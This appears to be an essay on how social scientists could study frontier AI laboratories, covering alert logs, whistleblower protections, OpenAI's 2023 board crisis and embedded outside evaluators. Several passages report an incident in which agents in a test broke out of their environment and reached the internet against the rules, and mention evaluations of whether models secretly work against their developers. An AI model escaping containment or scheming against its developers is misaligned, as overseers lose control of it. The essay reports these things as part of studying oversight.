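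The most useful evidence would be a log of every similar alert over the past year, with the decision staff made each time. If staff stopped nine runs in ten, whether or not a launch was coming, letting the June run continue would look like an individual mistake. If they stopped only one in ten all year, letting runs continue would look like a habit. Competitive pressure would be the better explanation if they stopped eight in ten in quiet months but only three in ten in the weeks before a launch. Even that pattern wouldn't be conclusive, because tests just before a launch may produce more false alarms, so researchers would have to compare alerts of similar severity.

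Interviews and messages could add what the log leaves out. Researchers could ask the on-call staff whether they believed they had the authority to stop the run, and whether anyone had been criticised for stopping one before. They could ask the team that saw the message board in May who they told about it. Messages from 5 to 7 July would show who wanted the tests to resume, whether anyone objected, and whether anyone was waiting for the results.

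On the present evidence, engineering errors gave the agents a way out, and OpenAI then failed to pass on or act on the warnings it had. The second failure is organisational, but it does not prove Robinson's broader claim about culture. Even in an airline or hospital with a good safety record, one team can fail to pass a warning to another. The claim would be much stronger if the log recorded staff dismissing the same kind of warning month after month.

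## What can be learned about secretive companies from outside?

OpenAI could settle several questions about its incidents by publishing its alert log, but outsiders can't make it do so without legal force. Anthropologists have argued for more than 50 years about how to study institutions that can refuse to be studied. In her 1972 essay "Up the Anthropologist", published in the book *Reinventing Anthropology*, Laura Nader of Berkeley called on her colleagues to "study up". They had written a great deal about villagers and the poor, but very little about the banks, insurers and government agencies that shaped poor people's lives.

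Nader argued that anthropologists could study powerful people, despite the usual objection that such people are busy, can say no, and can make trouble for a researcher who annoys them. She said anthropologists had always had to win over reluctant people, and could work from documents and interviews if they couldn't move in. In the 1980s Hugh Gusterson studied the physicists who designed nuclear weapons at Livermore in California. He couldn't enter the secret parts of the laboratory, so he lived in the town, joined in its social life and interviewed people about their work. The anthropologist Daniel Souleles notes that Gusterson even suggested anthropologists might have to rethink their attachment to participant observation.

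Access may be less of an obstacle than Americans assume. *Elite Ethnography*, a chapter comparing American and French research, points out that Michel and Monique Pinçon-Charlot have long studied the French upper classes. Unlike rich families, AI companies have trade secrets and legal departments, but their staff can be quite willing to talk at a party, as Jasmine Sun's off-the-record interviews showed.

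### What each source leaves out

A company's own documents are biased towards making it look careful. They mislead by omission more often than by lying, because investors and regulators can punish a lie. California now forbids large AI developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The law makes definite claims more trustworthy, but it also gives company lawyers a reason to delete them.

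Job advertisements can reveal more, because a company has to tell applicants what the work is. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity, which showed that the job of running its safety framework was open. Advertisements can overstate what a company does, since it may never fill the post or may give it little authority. Like staff counts from public profiles, they also miss some people, such as those who move between teams.

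A lawsuit can bring out documents that a company would not have chosen to publish. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026, produced text messages, internal memos and hours of sworn testimony about the company's leaders. But court filings tend to be one-sided, because lawyers pick the passages that help their client. Filings also cover only disputes that somebody thought worth suing over.

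Witnesses under oath risk prosecution if they lie, and the other side can cross-examine them. But they have rehearsed with lawyers, they answer only the questions they are asked, and they often testify years after the event. When Musk's lawyer asked Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, what he had thought his OpenAI equity was worth in November 2023, Sutskever's lawyer told him not to give a figure. The figure might have helped sociologists explain why he changed sides that month.

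People who leak documents usually want to embarrass someone, so leaks show more of the quarrels than of the routine work. Even a genuine memo can mislead a reader who hasn't seen the reply.

Former staff are freer to speak than current staff, but people who resign differ from those who stay. Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied how to prepare for human-level AI, and left after the company dissolved the team in 2024. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports her testimony that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products. She may well be right, but colleagues who welcomed the change had less reason to leave, and Musk's lawyers had no reason to call them as witnesses. Equity can bias former staff in the opposite direction, since public criticism might reduce its value. Researchers could partly correct for both biases by looking for people who left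 for reasons unrelated to the company, such as a move to another city.

Journalists who write books check facts and talk to many people, but because a book needs a plot, they tend to give more space to clashes between leaders than to uneventful meetings. They also depend on access that a company can withdraw. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* describes Karen Hao as one of the few journalists to get inside OpenAI. Hao says the company refused to talk to her for three years after she published a critical profile in 2020.

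### What staff are allowed to say

Two kinds of contract limit what people can say about a company. A non-disclosure agreement forbids them to reveal confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even if everything they say is already public.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which also forbade them to mention that it existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he put the equity at about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that contained such terms.

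Within days, OpenAI told former staff that it would not take their equity and released them from their non-disparagement terms, except where the company was bound by them too. It kept its confidentiality agreements in place. OpenAI had announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline for staff and contractors two months earlier, when former staff could still lose their equity for criticizing the company. That summer, Anthropic admitted that it had put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements and said it was removing them.

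In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to drop agreements that bar people from criticising them over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who make confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed. They argued mainly that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers of AI aren't yet illegal.

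Legislators have since dealt with part of this:

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Employees who handle serious safety risks; other employees for breaches of the law only | Catastrophic risks, and breaches of the law | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers with power to act |
| EU whistleblower directive, which covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, shareholders, applicants and former staff | Breaches of EU law in listed fields | The company or an authority; the public if neither acts or danger is imminent |
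| Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 | Employees and most other workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety | The employer or a regulator; the press only under strict conditions |
| New York's labour law | Employees, former employees and many contractors | Breaches of the law, and substantial and specific dangers to the public | A supervisor or a public body |

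SB 53 bars developers from enforcing any policy or agreement that prevents covered employees from reporting, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the whistleblower every month, and tell directors about the reports every quarter, except for any director whom a report accuses (Tech Policy Press).

Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds serious gaps. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It doesn't protect contractors or outside evaluators, and it is unclear exactly which employees it covers. The fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, though the whistleblower can also sue. Outsiders can't always tell which companies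 the law applies to, because the threshold depends on computing power, which companies rarely disclose. In January 2026 the Institute could identify only OpenAI and xAI as covered from public information.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer had wanted to tell the state in June 2026 that agents in a test were reaching the internet against the rules. The engineer would have had to judge whether this could plausibly lead to $1 billion in damage, or whether it broke the law or OpenAI's own framework. Many people would have kept quiet rather than guess. The whistleblower law also protects reports to officials and managers but not conversations with researchers, so an employee who tells a sociologist something confidential still bears all the risk.

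### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The dismissal is probably the best-documented decision any AI company has made, because the board, a law firm, several reporters and a court have all produced accounts of it.

OpenAI (2023) published the board's explanation the same day. After "a deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no examples.

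The board that replaced it hired the law firm WilmerHale, which read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report. WilmerHale found that trust between the earlier directors and Altman had broken down, that they had the right to dismiss him, and that his conduct didn't require them to. It also found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond. That fits badly with the "deliberative review" in the board's statement, though WilmerHale judged that the statement had described the board's reasons accurately.

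The new directors had already kept Altman in the job, so they would have found a damning report awkward. A commenter in a forum thread, *An OA update*, had heard that the investigators weren't offering witnesses confidentiality. This is hearsay, but if it is true, staff with complaints about Altman had good reason not to share them.

Testimony in Musk's lawsuit was much harsher. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Associated Press, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout*, 2026). Her fellow director Tasha McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what he told them. Altman answered that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not been trying to deceive the board (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

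Even reports of the same testimony can conflict, so a reader who relies on one article could blame the wrong person. In Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, recalls that Musk was "creating chaos" among executives. In Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she says this about Altman. Bloomberg's version is almost certainly a mistake, since Musk had left OpenAI years before the events she was describing.

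The accusers also weren't independent of one another. Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". According to *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a forum user's copy of excerpts from his sworn evidence, most or perhaps all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever also repeated a story that Murati had heard from a colleague about why Altman had left an earlier job, but he never asked the colleague about it.

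The claim that matters most for safety has the same weakness. Musk's lawyer said that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. An expert on non-profit boards testified that no board could accept such conduct, but he was assuming that the claim was true. Sutskever's memo also dealt with the matter, but he admitted that he didn't know whether the safety board had reviewed the model, and that he hadn't spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. None of these three people knew first-hand whether the claim was true, so Kwon's own account and the safety board's records would be better evidence than all three.

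Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a witness is three times as likely to make it if it is true as if it is false. Three witnesses who each saw the event would raise the claim's probability to about 96 per cent. If all three heard the claim from one witness, the probability would rise only to 75 per cent.

Some of the evidence came from people other than Murati. In 2024 Toner said in an interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman hadn't told directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. Directors know first-hand what their chief executive has told them. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) also mentions Dario Amodei's memos, which are a separate source. He left OpenAI at the end of 2020, so anything he wrote while there can't depend on Murati's screenshots, but it also isn't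 evidence of what happened in 2023.

All the accounts indicate that the directors had stopped trusting Altman and that they moved fast. Sutskever, who had been weighing his concerns for about a year, called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. WilmerHale found that the directors hadn't expected to destabilise the company. These points are probably right, since people who otherwise agree on little accept them.

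Accounts differ on how much safety had to do with the OpenAI board's decision to fire Sam Altman in 2023. WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and Bret Taylor, the new chairman, called it "simply a breakdown in trust", according to OODA Loop (2024). Former director Helen Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be right. Even if the directors didn't think any particular product was dangerous, they couldn't oversee safety if they couldn't trust what they were told about it.

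The trial didn't settle whether Altman had deceived anyone, because the jury decided after two hours that Musk had sued too late and never ruled on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The staff letter doesn't show why so many people signed. They may have admired Altman, feared for the company, or wanted to protect a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Interviews that week, before anyone knew the outcome, might have separated these motives.

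OpenAI's board used its legal power to remove Altman as chief executive, but staff and investors forced a reversal within days. This is the most useful finding for catastrophic risk, and it holds whether or not Altman was honest. Anyone whose safety plan relies on the board to overrule management has to explain why staff and investors wouldn't force another reversal.

### Protecting the people who talk

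In 1958 Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman published a study of a small town in New York State that they called Springdale. They changed everyone's name, but the residents recognised one another at once. At the next Fourth of July parade, some rode in cars labelled with their pseudonyms, and last came a manure spreader carrying an effigy of the author.

The AI safety community is small enough that a job description can identify someone. Suppose 120 people have worked on safety at a company. A quarter are women, one in ten worked on biological weapons, and one in five left last year. If these traits are unrelated, a researcher who attributes a quote to "a woman who worked on biological weapons and left last year" has a better than even chance of describing only one person. Her former colleagues would need fewer details, because they would recognize her stories.

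Researchers can't always keep their notes private. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, said his subpoena demanded private messages with former OpenAI employees, among others. Before people agree to talk, an interviewer should therefore tell them that a court might order the release of the notes. The interviewer should also avoid recording names that the study doesn't need.

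Consent is also complicated when participants describe their bosses. In *How to think about people who don't want to be studied*, Souleles argues that anthropologists designed much of their ethics to protect people with little power, and that studying the powerful raises different problems. Higgins and Kunz, in *Studying elites*, define elites as people with vastly disproportionate control over or access to a resource. A chief executive who controls a large share of the world's computing power clearly fits this definition, and he shouldn't be able to veto an account of how he used it. High pay alone doesn't make someone a member of the elite in this sense, so a junior engineer wouldn't count even if she earned several times as much as the sociologist interviewing her.

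A researcher can protect a source inside a company by giving her a vague job title, waiting a year before publishing, or splitting her quotations between two pseudonyms. But a vague title makes it hard for readers to judge how much she knew, and with two pseudonyms they may count her as two witnesses who agree. A university archive could hold the real names under seal and confirm how many people the quotations came from, although a court might be able to unseal the names.

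## What happens when observers work inside the laboratory?

Hugh Gusterson campaigned for a nuclear freeze before he became an anthropologist and studied Livermore's weapons designers from the town around the laboratory. During about two years there, starting in 1987, he went to local churches and clubs and ate in a laboratory cafeteria open to visitors. He also interviewed protesters who wanted to close the laboratory. In a later essay he called this mixture "polymorphous engagement", meaning that he met people in many scattered places and drew on very different kinds of sources.

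In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), Gusterson tried to explain how these people came to feel at ease with making weapons that could kill millions. Some had opposed the Vietnam War, and many went to church. Nearly all of them believed that the weapons prevented war and that building them well was therefore ethical. Recruits usually learned this reasoning on the job. They worked outside the secret area for months while investigators looked into their lives. Once cleared, they shared secrets with colleagues that they couldn't tell their spouses. People at the laboratory treated ethics as a private matter and seldom discussed it at work.

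Nuclear tests did the most to make the weapons designers comfortable. A designer had to compete for a place in the schedule, defend the design against colleagues who looked for faults in it, and then wait for the explosion under the Nevada desert. Gusterson interpreted this as a ritual, like those that turn young people into adults. A successful test made the designer's reputation. It also showed everyone involved that a bomb that terrified outsiders did what its makers had calculated, and after enough tests they felt in control of it. But their peace of mind depended on governments never using the bombs, and a test could only show that a bomb would work. Staff at an AI company may come to trust a model in much the same way, after months of getting it through its tests.

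The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton argued that people who live with nuclear weapons numb themselves to the horror. Gusterson thought this explained too little, because the protesters had also learned what to feel, partly from films and talks about Hiroshima. His own account is limited because he couldn't sit in on secret design reviews and knew about them only from what people told him. He also couldn't separate the effect of working at Livermore from the effect of who applied and who left. His book came too late to influence nuclear testing, which Congress had suspended in 1992.

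### Invited in, then replaced

Paul Rabinow, an anthropologist at Berkeley, had an official position inside the organisation he studied. In 2006 the US National Science Foundation began funding SynBERC, a centre where biologists and engineers from Berkeley, MIT, Harvard and other universities tried to build living things from standard genetic parts. The foundation also wanted the centre to deal with ethics and society, so SynBERC set up a research programme called Human Practices. Rabinow and Kenneth Oye, a political scientist at MIT, led the programme, and Gaymon Bennett worked with Rabinow at Berkeley.

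Rabinow and Bennett wanted to define problems together with the biologists, and they wanted the answers to change how the biologists worked. They thought ethicists in the Human Genome Project had usually commented on consequences after the scientists had made their choices, and they didn't want that role. They pressed hardest on security. Biologists' safety rules dated from the 1970s and dealt mostly with accidents, but cheap genetic parts might also help somebody who meant harm.

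In *Designing Human Practices* (2012), Rabinow and Bennett describe the biologists as largely indifferent. A biologist's career depended on papers, patents and new companies, and biologists could ignore the Human Practices team without consequence. Rabinow and Bennett could attend meetings and ask questions, but couldn't make anyone act on the answers. They came to think that the centre mainly wanted them to manage the public's worries.

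The centre's leaders also had a reasonable complaint. They had to satisfy the foundation's reviewers, who wanted practical results, such as safety and security advice that engineers could follow. Rabinow and Bennett wrote conceptual essays in a vocabulary taken from philosophers such as John Dewey and Michel Foucault, and few bioengineers could use them. Around 2010 the centre replaced Rabinow with Drew Endy, a bioengineer. Work on the subject continued, and Oye, who worked on regulation and the risks of releasing engineered organisms, stayed and later directed the programme.

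Both accounts are believable, because the two sides seem never to have agreed on what they owed each other. The biologists thought they had taken on advisers, while Rabinow thought he had joined a shared inquiry. They might have discovered this disagreement in 2006 if they had been required to write down who must reply to a security concern, how quickly, and what the team would produce in return.

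### Four questions about a decision

Erik Fisher, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, asked less of his hosts. In his programme, Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), a social scientist spends about 12 weeks in a laboratory and regularly talks to researchers about a decision they are making. Together they note the opportunity (what the researcher has to decide), the considerations that bear on it, the alternatives, and the possible outcomes, including those for people outside the laboratory. They repeat this with later decisions, so researchers can see which considerations they keep leaving out.

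People under pressure skip these questions, so asking them matters even though they sound simple. If somebody had asked OpenAI's on-call staff for alternatives when they let the June hacking test continue, the staff would probably have mentioned pausing it overnight.

Fisher first tried the method in a nanotechnology laboratory at the University of Colorado, where he recorded changes to the choice of catalyst, the apparatus and waste disposal. From 2009 the National Science Foundation funded a larger project, in which ten doctoral students each worked in two laboratories, one in their own country and one abroad. Later studies raised the total from 20 laboratories to more than 30. Participants reported new research ideas as well as safer procedures, which may be why they tolerated the questions. Steven Flipse used the method in a biotechnology company, where researchers began to see some social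 questions as part of their job.

The comparison behind these results is weak. The laboratories volunteered, and the social scientist who asked the questions also recorded the changes and had good reason to hope for some. Even when researchers who had these conversations could be compared with colleagues who didn't, the groups were tiny and worked in the same rooms, so ideas could spread between them. Each student had only two laboratories, so nobody could tell whether a difference came from the country, the field or the personalities. The changes also required little sacrifice. A chemist loses very little by switching to a safer catalyst, whereas a product manager who delays a launch may lose a promotion.

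### What the companies promised, and whom they let in

Anthropic's chief executive offered outsiders much broader access on 12 September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether Anthropic kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would have a desk, a badge and company computers, and could talk directly to staff and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

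Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-level access, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports. Later that month both companies signed the White House accord, which commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" but not to give that evaluator employee-level access.

The companies then bargained over the details. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and under one proposal company employees would watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights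 over the full text of reports.

Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that six METR employees have office space and company hardware, and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, goes through the terms.

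| Evaluator and company | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk staff can see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity charity, at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
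| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Lessons from the work as it goes on |

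OpenAI also agreed that METR would look for misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks). This is serious work, and METR can set its own priorities within it. But the Apollo team will be at OpenAI for four months and Transluce for six weeks. None of the evaluators can read Slack, the company's internal chat system, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. thezvi points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list. OpenAI hasn't yet done what Altman promised, though it calls this a first phase and may still do so.

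Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was also odd. In September it named the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

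### Testing a model and watching a decision

These arrangements mostly suit people who test models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that outside testers often get too little access to the model, too little information and too little time. A tester who has enough of all three can find out what a model does under certain conditions, though even that is hard. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it's very difficult to learn much from such results about what a model does outside the test settings.

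An ethnographer would want to know what people did with the result, including who read it, whether anyone called it too weak to matter, and whether anyone suggested waiting. We need those answers to judge the company, though testers can do without them.

METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, which ran from 12 August to 29 October, came closer to observing from inside the laboratory than most evaluations because METR interviewed staff as well as reading internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. In informal Slack polls, employees had guessed that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave those answers very little weight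 because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

An ethnographer would have sat beside some of these employees for a few weeks and written down what they did with the time they saved. Like Forsythe's knowledge engineers, Anthropic's researchers may have overlooked their meetings and maintenance work when they answered the poll, which would help explain why they felt they had sped up much more than the company had.

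An ethnographer studying decisions would need to be present when people make them, which is harder than getting a place in the laboratory. OpenAI's on-call staff were working on a Saturday when they decided to let the June test run. If decisions were equally likely at any hour, someone working 40 hours a week would be present for only about 24 per cent of them. The ethnographer would need to read the chat and the alert log, attend meetings of a body like the Safety Advisory Group, and stay long enough to see some uneventful launches for comparison.

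Publication terms that suit a tester can make ethnography impossible. Apollo cannot publish information from its discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to attest, which is a useful protection. The rule is tolerable for claims about training data, which can be checked against the data itself. But suppose an engineer says she kept quiet in a meeting because her manager wanted to launch on Tuesday. No log could confirm her reason, so an ethnographer bound by this rule could publish it only if the company attested to it. Ethnographers would need the right to publish what people tell them, with those people's consent and without their names.

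People would also have to feel safe talking to her. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Balesni on former colleagues who "worry their personal phones will be searched". Whoever is right, staff who have heard this will be careful about what they tell her. A written promise that nobody will be punished for giving an interview would help, and so would interviews away from the office. METR has asked for private staff interviews in its proposals.

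Consent is easier to arrange with a model's testers than with a roomful of employees. If one person at a meeting objects, the ethnographer either leaves or records everyone except that person. She would also have to decide in advance what to do if she saw something dangerous. Ethnographers usually try not to interfere, but few would defend holding back if agents were breaking out of a test environment and the night shift had decided to ignore it. Her agreement with the company should therefore name the people she may warn, inside and outside the company.

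She would have to write faster than anthropologists normally do. Gusterson's book appeared about seven years after his fieldwork, and an AI company may replace its best model several times a year. Short monthly notes to the safety team could be useful while decisions were still open, and she could publish a longer account later. But staff who knew that their managers would read the notes next month might stop talking to her. Fisher's method avoids part of this problem by returning the observations to the person who made the decision.

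### Would the observer stay independent?

Amodei cites banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. The precedent is useful partly because it shows how such supervision can fail. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. He found that examiners had become too deferential to the banks. One person told him of seeing "the capture set in" within three weeks on the job. Those examiners had a public employer and legal authority, whereas an evaluator at an AI company may have neither and may also hope to work there.

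Two judgements that METR published about Anthropic are good evidence that its reviewers have not been captured. In May 2026 METR (2026) wrote of Anthropic's case about the risks of automated research, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

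Public disagreement may not rule out every kind of capture. METR's staff and Anthropic's safety staff belong to the same small community, with many of the same friends and founding texts, so they can argue sharply about a threshold while sharing assumptions that neither side notices. A second observer from another background, such as the study of refineries or hospitals, would be more likely to ask about those assumptions.

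An observer also depends on the company for access, so even a brave evaluator may soften a sentence to get invited back. METR acknowledged that such considerations had influenced its wording about the Hugging Face attack. Until recently a company could also block publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto it, although Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but readers can't see any reviews that companies vetoed.

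An evaluator depends less on any one company if it has other hosts and its own money, and METR has both. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let it examine their most capable internal models, so no single company could have ended the exercise by refusing. METR also raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. A lone ethnographer with a two-year grant and one field site would be much easier to pressure. She would do better to work through a university that had signed the agreement and could publish if the company withdrew her badge.

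In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed embedded evaluators as one of five elements of a law on frontier AI. At present, companies choose their own evaluators and could stop admitting them. If a public body chose the evaluators and companies had to admit them by law, a harsh report would no longer put the evaluators' access at risk. Beim's findings suggest that this wouldn't be enough, since supervisors with legal powers still learned to defer to the firms they supervised.

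METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the speed-up. METR was free to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details could show rivals how to go faster, which would make the danger worse. He also said that the study began well before the September pledge and was separate from it.

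McCandlish gives a good reason to withhold a training method, but a laboratory could also use it as an excuse to withhold nearly anything about AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and that researchers can't develop any if they have to take each other's conclusions on trust. An ethnographer's evidence might be easier to release. A note that two managers overruled a safety team wouldn't help a competitor train a model, though it might embarrass the laboratory more.

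Companies can also point to an observer as proof that they are careful. Rabinow and Bennett felt that SynBERC had used them in roughly this way. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was studying it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI gain if outside evaluators make new regulation seem unnecessary. An evaluator's presence should reassure us only to the extent that the evaluator could find a problem and tell us about it. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a company has a serious hidden problem, and that an evaluator would find such a problem 60 per cent of the time, would never raise a false alarm, and could publish half of what they found. If the evaluator reports nothing, the chance of a problem falls only to about 15 per cent. It would fall to about 9 per cent if the evaluator could publish everything they found.

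But an observer can also produce unwelcome news, as METR did when it reported that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as before. Less than two months earlier, the company's chief executive had published an essay calling for a slower pace. The report may have pleased some investors, but it conflicted with the essay's message of restraint. Observers could also agree in advance on how the company may describe them in public, and keep the right to correct that description. METR already opens its reviews by stating what the company was entitled to remove.

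## How useful is this research against catastrophic risk?

An observer with access to a laboratory and the right to publish still has to find something that makes a catastrophe less likely, and has to reduce the risk more than they could by spending the same years on other work.

### The case for studying developers first

The case for this research starts with how few people make the important decisions. Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours that the personal beliefs of AI's builders can be "load bearing" for decisions about what they build and who gets it. According to a Brookings commentary, these builders deserve more attention and their chief executives less, because companies can't easily replace the builders. The commentary repeats an unnamed technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a leading model, though the number has since grown. People who know how to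 build a model don't necessarily have the authority to stop one, but staff can influence a company without formal authority, as OpenAI's did when they got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023.

Another argument for this research is that hardly anyone does it. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that research on AI risk has concentrated on what the systems might do and has paid "far less attention" to whether the organisations building them drift towards failure. They compare the Challenger launch, the Three Mile Island accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and find four conditions behind them: pressure to produce, false confidence from earlier successes, warnings that don't reach anyone able to act, and overseers who have grown too close to the industry. They think the frontier laboratories have all four. Their evidence about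 the laboratories is much weaker than their evidence about Boeing, because they relied on published work and public resignations and did not observe any laboratory themselves.

A gap in another paper supports their point about neglect. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list the unsolved problems at each stage of an organisation's AI risk management. To keep the project manageable, they leave out how organisations consult people, monitor their own process, and record and report what they find. An ethnographer in a laboratory would be well placed to study these activities.

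Sociotechnical researchers also already have suitable methods. In *Science* in 2023, Lazar and Nelson argued that "only a sociotechnical approach" could truly limit the dangers of advanced AI. They were defending the whole approach, which includes studies of users and affected communities as well as developers. Shazeda Ahmed's argument is more specific to the AI safety community. Princeton CITP's announcement of her talk describes understanding the community's epistemic culture as "crucial" to evaluating its claims. That is a good reason to study the community, but better evaluation reduces risk only if it changes someone's decisions.

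None of these authors ranks the study of developers above other work that sociotechnical researchers could do, and no published argument for that ranking has been found. Barkett and colleagues come closest, but they compare neglected organisational risk with well-studied technical risk rather than one kind of social research with another.

The argument from neglect is also weaker than it looks. The first few researchers may learn a lot with little effort if AI companies are little studied only because nobody thought to study them. But if the companies keep researchers out, new researchers may do no better than earlier ones. Barkett and colleagues say they chose to study past disasters partly because intact organisations withhold the records such a study needs.

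### A simple model

We can estimate the expected benefit of a study by multiplying four factors:

*benefit = chance of access × chance of a relevant finding × chance that someone acts on it × risk removed if they do*

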